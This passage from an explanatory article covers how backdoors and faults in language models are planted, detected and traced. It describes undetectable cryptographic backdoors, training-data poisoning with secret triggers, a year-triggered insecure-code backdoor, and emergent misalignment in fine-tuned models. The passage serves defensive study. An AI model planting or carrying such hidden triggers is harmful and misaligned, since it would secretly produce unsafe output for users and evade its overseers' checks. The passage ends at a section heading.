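In outline, the attacker picks a secret key $k$ and draws the random weights so that $g_i \cdot k$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each term and therefore the decision. The weights look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key. Telling the difference would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

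This backdoor is easier to copy than the first. The same key works on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$. With the signature construction, seeing even many such pairs doesn't help anyone create another pair.

Neither proof shows that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors. Most networks start from random weights, but gradient descent then changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the second kind of backdoor as a proof of concept and leave open whether it could survive these changes. The signature check doesn't have this problem, because an attacker can add it after training and make it resistant to further training. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A clean scan therefore can't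 guarantee that a model from an untrusted supplier is safe.

An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less freedom, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Let $S$ be a set of examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger, and let $B(M, x)$ be 1 if model $M$ shows the planted behaviour on input $x$. Then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

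is itself a classifier that recognises the trigger. If the attacker's training produces a reliable backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat that training and get an equally reliable recogniser. And if a trigger is too complex for any efficient method to learn from examples, poisoning can't install it in the first place.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with inputs of 16 numbers between 0 and 1023. In one version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 in one secret position. With 10,000 triggering examples, the attacker's models told triggering inputs from others with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85–93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models then stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

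The result applies only to a defender who already has examples of the trigger, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples by running an older trigger-reconstruction tool on the backdoored model. This worked well when the trigger combined up to eight strings and mostly failed at ten. But the tool searched for inputs that produce the planted sentence, so the defender had to know the effect already. A defender who doesn't know it may have to get examples from logs of a failure that has already happened.

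## How does diagnosing learned weights differ from diagnosing hardware?

A technician can often find and replace a bad memory module without knowing anything about the programs that used it, but nobody can do the same for a handful of bad weights in a language model. The technician has to know what each part should do, be able to test parts separately and have good spares. These conditions rarely hold for weights, although they don't hold for some hardware faults either.

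### Finding a stuck line in a circuit

Every component of a digital circuit has a specification. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Physical defects take countless forms, so engineers work with a fault model, a short list of ways a part can fail. In the most common fault model, a line in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1, whatever value it should carry.

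Consider a circuit with three inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$. An AND gate combines $a$ and $b$ into $d$, and an OR gate combines $d$ and $c$ into the output $y$:

$$d = a \wedge b, \qquad y = d \vee c.$$

Suppose $d$ is stuck at 0. A test can expose this only if $d$ should be 1, which requires $a$ and $b$ to be 1. The error must also reach the output, which requires $c$ to be 0, because $y$ is 1 whenever $c$ is 1. Only one of the eight possible test patterns, 110, meets both conditions. For that pattern, a healthy circuit outputs 1 and the faulty one outputs 0.

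The circuit has five lines, so it has ten possible stuck-at faults. Four patterns (110, 001, 010 and 100) expose all ten, and the combination of failing patterns narrows down the fault.

| Patterns that give the wrong output | Fault |
|---|---|
| 110 | $a$, $b$ or $d$ stuck at 0 |
| 001 | $c$ stuck at 0 |
| 110 and 001 | $y$ stuck at 0 |
| 010 | $a$ stuck at 1 |
| 100 | $b$ stuck at 1 |
| 010 and 100 | $c$, $d$ or $y$ stuck at 1 |

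The output equals $c$ whether $a$, $b$ or $d$ is stuck at 0, so no external test can distinguish the three faults. The difference hardly matters to a technician who is going to replace the whole chip.

For large chips, software works out the test patterns from the circuit diagram. This is manageable because there are only two stuck-at faults per line, while the number of possible inputs doubles with every input line. Many chips also have a built-in self-test, which feeds patterns to parts of the chip and compares the results with stored correct results. A technician who can't access the inside of a unit can move it to another machine. If the failure moves with it, the unit is faulty.

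### No specification for a single weight

An AND gate's output can be judged right or wrong, but a single learned weight, such as 0.013, cannot. In *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) attribute this difference to where a system's decision logic comes from. Developers write it into the code of conventional software, whereas a neural network derives it from data.

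Very different weights can be equally acceptable. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B twice on the same mathematics questions, in different orders (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*). The two versions scored 37% and 39% on the test but disagreed on 57% of the answers. Neither set of weights is the correct one, so neither can be used as a specification to check the other.

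Even a weight that a model depends on heavily doesn't need one particular value. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting one weight from the small model OLMo-1B, which made the model collapse. Training a small patch elsewhere recovered about 93% of the lost performance, and the patch did not simply relearn the deleted value. This is one informal experiment, but it fits what Ma and colleagues found.

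Without specifications for the parts, a tester can judge only what the whole model does. Test patterns are also harder to compute. In the two-gate circuit, an engineer can work backwards from the output to find exactly which input exposes a fault. Gradient search, the nearest equivalent for a language model, is much less exact.

### Setting a weight to zero

Setting a weight to zero is the equivalent of a stuck-at-0 fault. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Zeroing 7,000 of the largest weights lowered its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 70.1% to 69.2%. Zeroing one particular weight instead lowered it to 35.1% and made the model write gibberish. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without that weight, the most likely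 next word was "the", at 9%.

Yu and colleagues call this a super weight, and they can find one with a single prompt. A super weight sits in a matrix $W$ that multiplies a list of inputs $X$ to give outputs $Y$:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk}.$$

If one input and one output are far larger than all the others, a single product probably dominates the sum, so $Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik} W_{jk}$. The positions of the two extreme values give $j$ and $k$, which identify the weight. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had at most three super weights, and none had more than six.

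In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models by zeroing the weights that Yu's team had listed. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights they found, saw no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. That conclusion doesn't follow. Llama-7B's super weight isn't its largest weight, so they may have zeroed the wrong weights in the other five models.

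Larger parts of a network can be just as critical. Some models divide their work among many sub-networks called "experts", and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a few of these are pivotal.

Super weights show that some faults in a network have a precise location. But losing a super weight damages the model on nearly every input, so the failure is persistent. A backdoor affects only a few inputs, and these experiments give no evidence that a single weight causes it. Zeroing the super weight of the backdoored coding model would stop it from writing insecure code, but only because it could no longer write any code. A removal test is therefore informative only if the tester also checks that the model's other behaviour is intact.

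An important weight is not necessarily a good one to retrain. OLMo-1B answered 60.7% of a set of four-choice science questions correctly. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 weights they had ranked highest, its accuracy fell to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer instead raised its accuracy to 64.2%. They ran the random comparison only once, on this one small model.

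### Shared weights and self-repair

Most behaviours have no super weight of their own. A 2025 study by Yihong Liu and colleagues, cited by Subramanian and colleagues, examined the neurons that store particular kinds of fact. It found that many neurons contributed to each kind, some served several kinds, and switching off the neurons for one kind could impair others. The language-switching backdoors also share attention heads with ordinary French and German. An engineer therefore can't remove such a part as "faulty" without affecting other behaviours.

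Removal tests can also make a part look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also partly compensated for the loss of many individual attention heads in the later layers.

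Suppose that an attention head adds 3 points to the score of an insecure database call. When a tester disables it, other heads add 2 points more than before:

$$\text{change in score} = -3 + 2 = -1.$$

The tester sees a drop of 1 and underestimates the head's contribution by two-thirds. The tester can avoid this mistake by measuring what the head adds to the score while the network is intact.

Redundant circuits cause a similar problem in hardware, because a duplicate part can hide a stuck-at fault from every test at the output. But the designers added the duplicate and can switch it off during testing. Nobody designed the backup heads in a language model, so researchers have to find them by experiment.

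### Restarts, copies and voting

Restarting a computer clears its temporary state, but restarting a model reloads the same weights and clears at most the conversation. The failure therefore returns when the trigger appears again.

Even for conventional software, restarting is less useful than its popularity suggests. In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop reviewed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 for NASA. The software produced wrong output in 47 incidents and stopped or produced nothing in the other eight. Prokop judged that a reboot would have solved the problem in three of those eight but in only one of the 47. That one was the 1991 failure of a Patriot missile battery, where a rounding error grew the longer the system ran. The battery missed an incoming missile, and 28 soldiers died.

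These figures probably understate the value of restarting. The list contains only failures serious or well-known enough to leave a record, so it tends to miss faults that an operator cleared with a quick reboot. This may be why Grottke and colleagues are more optimistic about retrying. Input-triggered failures of a language model mostly resemble the 47 incidents with wrong output, since the model keeps answering.

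Engineers often guard against hardware failures by running several units and taking a majority vote. If three units each fail with a probability of 0.001, independently of one another, the earlier formula for a majority of three gives a failure probability of

$$3 \times 0.001^2 \times 0.999 + 0.001^3 \approx 0.000003,$$

or about three in a million. Now replace the units with three copies of a model that always fails when a request contains a trigger, and suppose that one request in 1,000 does. All three copies fail on that request, so the majority is wrong once in 1,000 requests, just as a single copy would be. That is more than 300 times as often as with independent units.

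Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. If 10% of each unit's failures occur in all three units at once and the rest are independent, the majority fails about once in 10,000 times, more than 30 times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

Prokop cites a 1990 experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs substantially more often than chance would predict. Using different programming languages would not have helped much. One possible reason is that teams given the same incomplete requirements leave out the same code. In Prokop's own review, 40% of the incidents involved missing code, often for a situation nobody had anticipated. She therefore recommends giving a backup its own requirements and tests, but she did not measure how many of the 55 incidents a backup would have prevented.

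Language models trained differently also share some failures but not others. One of the Western models that CrowdStrike tested could have served as a backup for the Falun Gong requests that DeepSeek-R1 refused. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers would have been a poor backup because it shared R1's biases.

An operator can estimate the overlap by running the backup on inputs that made the first model fail. Suppose each model fails on 0.1% of all requests, but the backup fails on 10% of those that the first model fails on. Both then fail on one request in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent. The estimate is based only on failures found so far, so it is a poor guide to triggers that nobody has discovered.

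### A processor core that got certain powers wrong

Hardware faults can also depend on the input. When files went missing from a database at Facebook (now Meta), *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) traced the loss to core 59 of one machine's processor. The software calculated each file's size before decompressing it and skipped any file whose size was zero. Core 59 returned 0 for $1.1^{53}$, which is about 156, so the software treated some files as empty. The same core calculated $1.1^{52}$ correctly.

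The failure looked intermittent at first because the software divided its work among many machines and cores. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong. When the engineers ran the program as a single thread, it failed every time for the same values on core 59. In the notation used earlier, $p(x, e)$ was 1 for those values of $x$ when $e$ was core 59, and 0 when $e$ was a healthy core. The engineers then reduced 430,000 lines of machine-level code to 60 that still reproduced the error, which let them identify the faulty instruction.

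Such cores are rare, but Facebook found hundreds of defective processors when it tested hundreds of thousands of machines. At Google, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported in *Cores that don't count* a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines, which manufacturing tests had missed. They also warn that a small change to a program can greatly alter how often a defective core causes errors, so a software update may seem to have introduced a bug that was already in the hardware.

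Engineers at both companies had to look for wrong results because the hardware reported no error. Dixit and colleagues recommend running calculations with known answers, either while a machine is out of service or in short tests alongside its normal work. Confirming and fixing the fault is easier than it is for a backdoor, because a healthy core elsewhere in the fleet gives the right value for $1.1^{53}$, and replacing the defective processor solves the problem.

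A design fault in hardware removes that advantage. Intel's early Pentium processors gave slightly wrong results for certain divisions because a lookup table lacked some entries. Every chip of that design had the same gap, so swapping one for another didn't help. Faults in trained weights are more like this case than like core 59. The important difference is whether a fault is in one copy or all of them, and hardware can have either kind.

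### Hardware errors that end up in the weights

A defective processor can also damage a model permanently if developers use it for training. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a hardware failure that gives a wrong result without reporting an error, and notes that it still occurs in AI chips despite extensive testing. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such errors, and Google estimated that one occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

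Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, paired each with a healthy machine, and trained the same model on both. They fixed the order of the arithmetic so that healthy machines produced identical results and any difference had to come from a defect. During pretraining, the loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) was nearly identical on healthy and faulty machines, but the models' weights gradually diverged.

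Despite the drift, most models fine-tuned on faulty machines scored about as well as those from healthy ones, and their answers differed from the healthy models' answers no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. On one faulty machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a set of reading questions. The resulting model answered none of them correctly, while the model from the healthy machine answered 90.8% correctly. The same faulty machine produced normal models for mathematics and science questions.

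Someone who received only the drifted weights could not tell that anything had gone wrong, because no list of correct weights exists. During training, however, developers can repeat a calculation and compare the results. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested a version of this idea that needs less computation. They flipped single bits in a GPU's matrix multiplications while training small language models, and effectively limited the damage by repeating the latest training step whenever they detected a suspicious update to the weights.

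The effect of flipping a bit depended heavily on its position in the number. The models used 16-bit numbers with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping a digit bit changes a number by at most half, while flipping the fourth-lowest exponent bit multiplies or divides it by 256, and flipping the highest multiplies or divides it by $2^{128}$. In the first experiment by Altenbernd and colleagues, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the model's performance. Errors in computing the gradients did more harm than errors in computing the model's predictions. These were stress tests on a single GPU, with faults far more frequent than in real training.

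Repeating a step helps diagnose an intermittent hardware fault because the fault probably won't affect the same calculation twice. But once a bad update is part of the weights, it will have the same effect each time a request is repeated.

### What weights make easier

Learned weights are stored in a file, so investigators can do things with them that they can't do with a chip. Several teams can examine identical copies and read every number. They can change one weight, test the model and restore the original value exactly. They can also check whether a copy has changed since release by comparing its checksum, a short number computed from the file, with the original's. By contrast, Ma and colleagues had their faulty machines only temporarily, because the cloud provider was going to repair them and return them to service.

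Measurement also disturbs hardware more. When Ma and colleagues compared results after every part of the calculation, the comparisons left the processors less busy, and one machine rarely made errors. With less frequent comparisons, the same machine produced wrong gradients at every step. Recording a model's activations need not change any of them. If the arithmetic is repeatable, an investigator can trace a behaviour through the network by running the same failure thousands of times and changing one thing each time.

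The table compares a physical defect in one unit of hardware with a fault in a model's weights.

| Aspect of diagnosis | Defect in one hardware unit | Fault in learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour of a part | Specified for each component | Undefined for a single weight |
| Fault model | Stuck-at faults cover many defects, but not all | No short list of likely faults |
| Test inputs | Software computes them from the circuit diagram | Searches find some, with no guarantee of coverage |
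| Finding the faulty part | Test results or a swap often identify it | Usually many shared weights, with rare exceptions such as super weights |
| Removing a part | The effect is predictable from the design | Other parts may compensate, or unrelated abilities may suffer |
| Replacing the unit | A healthy unit of the same design works | Every copy has the same fault |
| Restarting | Sometimes clears a temporary error | Reloads the fault |
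| Majority voting | Works well if failures are independent | Useless with identical copies, uncertain with different models |
| Dependence on input | Sometimes, as with core 59 | Common, and total for a well-made backdoor |
| Repeating the failure | May depend on load, temperature or age | Unlimited once the trigger and the serving conditions are known |
| Inspection | Limited access, and measuring can hide the fault | Every weight and activation is readable but hard to interpret |

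## How is a triggering input traced to its cause?

Suppose a customer reports that a coding model, given an eight-sentence prompt, wrote a database query that attackers could exploit. The engineers have ruled out the serving stack, so the fault is in the weights. Most of the prompt describes a web shop and the customer's coding preferences. The third sentence is "Current year: 2024", and the sixth asks for a function that looks up customers by name. The engineers don't know that the model has the year backdoor or that only these two sentences matter.

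### Cutting the prompt down

Testing every combination of the eight sentences would take 254 tests, leaving out the full prompt and the empty one. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes a method called delta debugging that usually needs far fewer. It splits the input in two and tests each half. If neither half fails, it splits the input into smaller pieces, then tests each piece alone and the input without that piece. Whenever a shorter version fails, the method continues from that version.

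Assume for now that the prompt fails whenever it contains sentences 3 and 6, and never otherwise.

| Test | Sentences kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–4; 5–8 | Both pass |
| 3–6 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | All pass |
| 7 | 3–8 | Fails, so 1 and 2 are unnecessary |
| 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | Passes |
| 9 | 3–6 | Fails, so 7 and 8 are unnecessary |
| 10–13 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | All pass |
| 14 | 4–6 | Passes |
| 15 | 3, 5, 6 | Fails, so 4 is unnecessary |
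| 16 | 3, 6 | Fails, so 5 is unnecessary |

The method stops after 16 tests, because sentences 3 and 6 have each already passed alone. Simple halving would have failed at the first step, because neither half contains both sentences. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a manuscript version of the paper, gives a maximum of $n^2 + 3n$ tests for $n$ pieces, or 88 for eight sentences. In one case study, the Mozilla web browser crashed after 95 user actions while printing a page with 896 lines of code. Delta debugging reduced the actions to three and the page to a single tag.

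The result is minimal only in that removing any one sentence makes the failure disappear. Another combination of sentences elsewhere in the prompt might also cause the failure. For example, Mozilla's page contained several tags of the kind that caused the crash, and the method returned one of them. Some surviving sentences may not be triggers. Sentence 6 survives because it contains the request for code, without which the model would not write a query.

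*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied delta debugging to language models that refuse harmless requests. The method reduced "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to the word "kill", and the model answered when the researchers replaced that word with "terminate". To keep the prompts readable, the method removes whole sentences first and tests single words only once one sentence is left. In the example above, it would therefore stop at sentences 3 and 6 without testing their individual words.

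Wrongful refusals fell by 69% on average when only the fragments that the method found were changed. This is good evidence that the fragments were part of the cause. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a fragment is the only cause, since a shortened prompt may be refused for a different reason from the original. One of their prompts asked for help with a misleading email for a security training exercise. The method reduced it to "create misleading", deleting the words that showed the request was harmless.

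Zeller found the same problem in ordinary software. Delta debugging reduced a random input that crashed Flex, a programming tool, to 2,121 characters. When the test also required the crash to occur at the original place in the program, the shortest input had 6,749 characters, so the shorter one had been causing a different crash. For the coding model, the test should look for the same type of weakness that the customer's query produced. Replacing deleted sentences with neutral ones of the same length also helps, in case the trigger is the length of the prompt.

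### Seventeen runs for one test

Now suppose that sentences 3 and 6 cause the failure in only a quarter of runs. A single run of a prompt that contains both has a 75% chance of passing, which would wrongly suggest that the sentences just removed were necessary. The chance that $n$ independent runs all pass is $0.75^n$:

$$0.75^{16} \approx 1.002\%, \qquad 0.75^{17} \approx 0.75\%.$$

Keeping the chance of missing the failure below 1% therefore takes 17 runs. In the table, 12 of the 16 versions lack one of the two sentences and need all 17. The other four will each typically fail within about four runs. The whole reduction takes about 220 runs, with a 3% chance of missing at least one of the four failures. Running each version only once would give a 0.4% chance of catching all four.

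The opposite mistake happens when a model sometimes writes insecure code without the trigger. If it does so in 1% of runs, there is a 16% chance of at least one such failure in 17 runs, and an 87% chance that at least one of the 12 versions that should pass will fail. The engineers might then discard a sentence that matters. They can require two failures instead of one, but they need 24 runs to keep the chance of a miss below 1%. They should also run the final prompt many more times, since a chance failure may have helped to select it.

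These figures assume that every run has the same chance of failing and doesn't affect the next. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes tests that vary in this way from tests whose results depend on what happened before, and recommends starting the second kind from the same state each time. For a language model, that means starting a new conversation for every run, with memory and stored answers switched off.

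*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes a method meant to reduce how often tests must be repeated. Valle and colleagues studied a program that assigns lifts to passengers and a simulated mobile robot, both of which can behave differently when a test is repeated. The method provisionally tries shorter versions of a failing test and repeats a test many times only to confirm a result. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which Valle and colleagues attribute to the removal of steps that had added random variation. A shortened prompt may likewise trigger a failure more often than the original, but it may also do so less often if the deleted text had made the failure more likely without being essential to it.

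### Matched pairs and rival descriptions

The engineers now have a short prompt that triggers the failure, but several descriptions of the trigger fit it. The model could be responding to the exact phrase "Current year: 2024", the number 2024, any statement of the current year, or the information that it is now 2024, however the prompt expresses it. The engineers can distinguish between these descriptions by testing new sentences for which the descriptions predict different behaviour.

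| New sentence | Exact phrase | The number 2024 | Any current year | The meaning "it is now 2024" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2023" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "The shop opened in 2024" | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "It is now the year after 2023" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Each sentence goes into a set of matched pairs, prompts that differ only in the suspected trigger. One prompt contains the sentence, and the other has a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place. The pairs should cover many coding tasks, because a description that fits only the customer's request isn't much use.

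Suppose the engineers run 40 pairs of prompts once each. In ten pairs, only the prompt with the new sentence fails, and the neutral prompt never fails alone. If the sentence had no effect, either prompt would be equally likely to be the one that failed in each of those ten pairs. The chance that it would be the prompt with the new sentence all ten times is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%.

Sometimes several explanations predict the same difference in behaviour. In OpenAI's example, researchers train a model to believe that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python. If the model then uses more of them, it may be writing for the grader, it may have inferred that users want them, or the training may have made them more prominent. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI gives the grader and another party, such as the user, conflicting preferences and checks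 whose preference the model follows.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Researchers can also use matched prompts to find which parts of the network carry the trigger's effect. In activation patching, they run both prompts, save the activations, and repeat one run with an activation copied from the other. If the output changes, that activation carries some of the difference between the two prompts.

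Take a toy network in which the score of an unsafe database call exceeds the score of a safe one by

$$G = -2 + 3h_1 + h_2.$$

Both activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are 0 without the trigger and 1 with it. The gap is therefore −2 without the trigger and 2 with it. Copying $h_1$ from the triggered run into the other run raises the gap to 1, which restores

$$\frac{1 - (-2)}{2 - (-2)} = 75\%$$

of the trigger's effect. Copying $h_2$ restores the other 25%. These percentages depend on what the researcher measures. If the two calls are the only options and the temperature is 1, the unsafe call has a probability of 12% without the trigger, 88% with it and 73% after copying $h_1$. Measured by probability, the same patch restores 80% of the effect.

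Patching in one direction can miss a part of the network altogether. Suppose that the gap is instead

$$G = -2 + 4h_1h_2.$$

Copying either activation alone into the run without the trigger now does nothing, because the other one is still 0. But copying a 0 into the triggered run removes the whole effect. Researchers therefore try both directions and have to allow for other parts of the network compensating for the change.

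Patching helped to locate the trigger's representation in the early layers of models with language-switching backdoors. But the Inria team's experiments on those backdoors showed that the part of a model that recognises the trigger need not be the part that changes the answer.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually takes part in many computations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

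$$a \approx \sum_i f_i d_i, \quad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and $f_i$ measures how active it is. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used these features to study emergent misalignment. They induced it in GPT-4o by fine-tuning on bad advice as well as on insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might draw malicious answers, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They kept the top 1,000 for a causal test called steering, which adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the model's activations as it writes.

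Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed malicious answers in the fine-tuned models. The rise in this feature's activation alone also separated the misaligned models from the others without error.

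Subtracting the feature gives more convincing evidence than adding it, because there may be many ways to make a normal model malicious. But subtracting a direction that represents toxic speech might suppress malicious answers whatever their cause. The feature also doesn't explain all of the behaviour. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but not state more falsehoods, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase falsehoods. No single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models.

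Ranking features by how much they strengthened also misses those that weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the weakened features and found several related to a helpful assistant. Steering experiments linked these causally to good behaviour. The persona features don't seem to be unique to GPT-4o, since *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) reports similar ones in Llama and Qwen.

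Researchers disagree about whether sparse autoencoders are the best tool for this. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on interpretability research, cites the finding that they do worse than simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with sparse autoencoders than with simpler methods, but acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew the misbehaviour, could reproduce it at will and had a version of the model from just before a short fine-tuning run.

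### Comparing good and bad answers from one model

Engineers investigating a customer's complaint may not have an earlier version of the model without the fault. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that needs only one model, as long as it sometimes answers the same prompt well and sometimes badly. The method looks for features that are active while the model reads the prompt and that make the bad answer more probable than the good one.

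The direct test would be to set one feature to its average level and measure how much less probable the answer becomes. Repeating that for two million features is too expensive, so they estimate the result with gradients. If $L$ is the answer's loss (the negative logarithm of its probability), $g_t$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to the activations $a_t$ at token $t$, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, then the attribution of feature $i$ is

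$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big).$$

Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average and each extra unit lowers the loss of the bad answer by 0.5. Its attribution is 1.5, so setting it to its average would divide the bad answer's probability by about 4.5. If its attribution for the good answer is 0.2, the difference of 1.3 makes the feature a candidate cause. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the gradients. The estimate is poor where the gradient changes quickly, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing check the 100 highest-ranked features by steering.

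The researchers tested this method on a model that had become misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the top 100 features changed the behaviour than when they chose features by comparing two models. The same feature ranked first both times. Texts with heated political argument activated it most, and the researchers called it "provocative". Adding it to a separate, well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%.

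Those increases show that the feature can worsen both behaviours, but not what share of the original misbehaviour it caused. A feature that makes any text more extreme could have the same effect without being the usual cause of either behaviour. To measure its share, a researcher would have to hold the feature at its average level in the original model and count how many bad answers remain.

An attribution graph extends the method from single features to chains of them. Its nodes are the words of one prompt, the features they activate and the possible next words. Each arrow gives an estimate of how much one node strengthens or weakens another. In 2025, Anthropic used such graphs to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku invents facts about some people but declines to answer questions about others. Features for declining to answer were on by default, and features for familiar names switched them off.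 A familiar name could therefore lead to an invented answer even when the model had little information about the person.

As a test, the researchers turned on the familiar-name features for an unknown man, and the model then claimed fairly consistently that he played chess. But they found attribution graphs informative for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those covered only part of the computation. Anthropic has since used attribution graphs, along with sparse autoencoder features, to assess the alignment of a new model.

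### Asking the model

The engineers could also ask the model why it wrote an insecure query. The model would generate its answer from the conversation so far, and ordinary training doesn't check such answers against the computation that produced the query. A programmer who read the same conversation could give an equally plausible reason. Even the model that Shen and colleagues trained to name its trigger often named phrases that nobody had planted.

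The reasoning a model writes before answering is somewhat better evidence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, which fits the features they found in GPT-4o. But OpenAI warns that written reasoning may not stay this informative, and some models don't write any.

Another approach uses a natural language autoencoder, in which one part is trained to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Anthropic used this method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Dubach describes one case in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*. A user wrote a despondent message at three in the morning, with a glass of vodka at hand, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the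 user for a native Russian speaker.

The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the association persisted when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so that word alone did not explain the behaviour. They eventually traced it to fine-tuning examples with translated prompts. If the answers in those examples stayed in the original language, the model would have learned to guess a user's first language from an English text and reply in it.

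The descriptions were useful here because they led to something the researchers could check in the training data. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that such descriptions can't be trusted alone. When the system's training started from entirely implausible descriptions, it still reconstructed activations almost as accurately as usual, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the text describes what the activation represents.

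### Back to the training data

Influence estimates try to find the training examples that made a bad answer more likely. In the simplest version, the developer computes how one training step on an example $z$ would change the loss of the bad answer $b$. The step moves the weights against the gradient of the example's loss, so

$$\Delta L(b) \approx -\eta\, \nabla L(z) \cdot \nabla L(b),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. In a model with only two weights, suppose that the gradient is (2, 1) for the bad answer and (3, 0) for the example. Their product is 6, so with a step size of 0.01 the loss falls by 0.06 and the bad answer becomes about 6% more probable. An example with a gradient of (−1, 2) has no effect, because the product is 0.

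Estimating the effect of removing one training example can be misleading when many examples teach the model the same thing. If a backdoor came from 250 poisoned documents, removing one would probably leave it intact, so each document would seem to have little influence. Developers therefore need to group similar examples and estimate the influence of the whole group. A text search can find the group if the examples share a phrase, but not if they share only a meaning.

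Retraining without the suspected examples is a more direct test, but it needs a control because the amount of bad data matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the coding examples were insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was wrong. Replacing any third of the insecure examples in the 75% mixture might therefore make the misalignment disappear. The control is to retrain without a random group of bad examples of the same size. The suspected examples are to blame only if removing them has a larger effect.

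Retraining a large model several times may cost too much, but developers usually save checkpoints, copies of the weights from different points in training. The first checkpoint that shows the failure narrows down when the model learned it. The responsible data may have come earlier, since a tendency can build up before it affects behaviour. In the experiments with mixed data, the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the tests did not yet detect any misalignment.

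### Goblins, from symptom to reward

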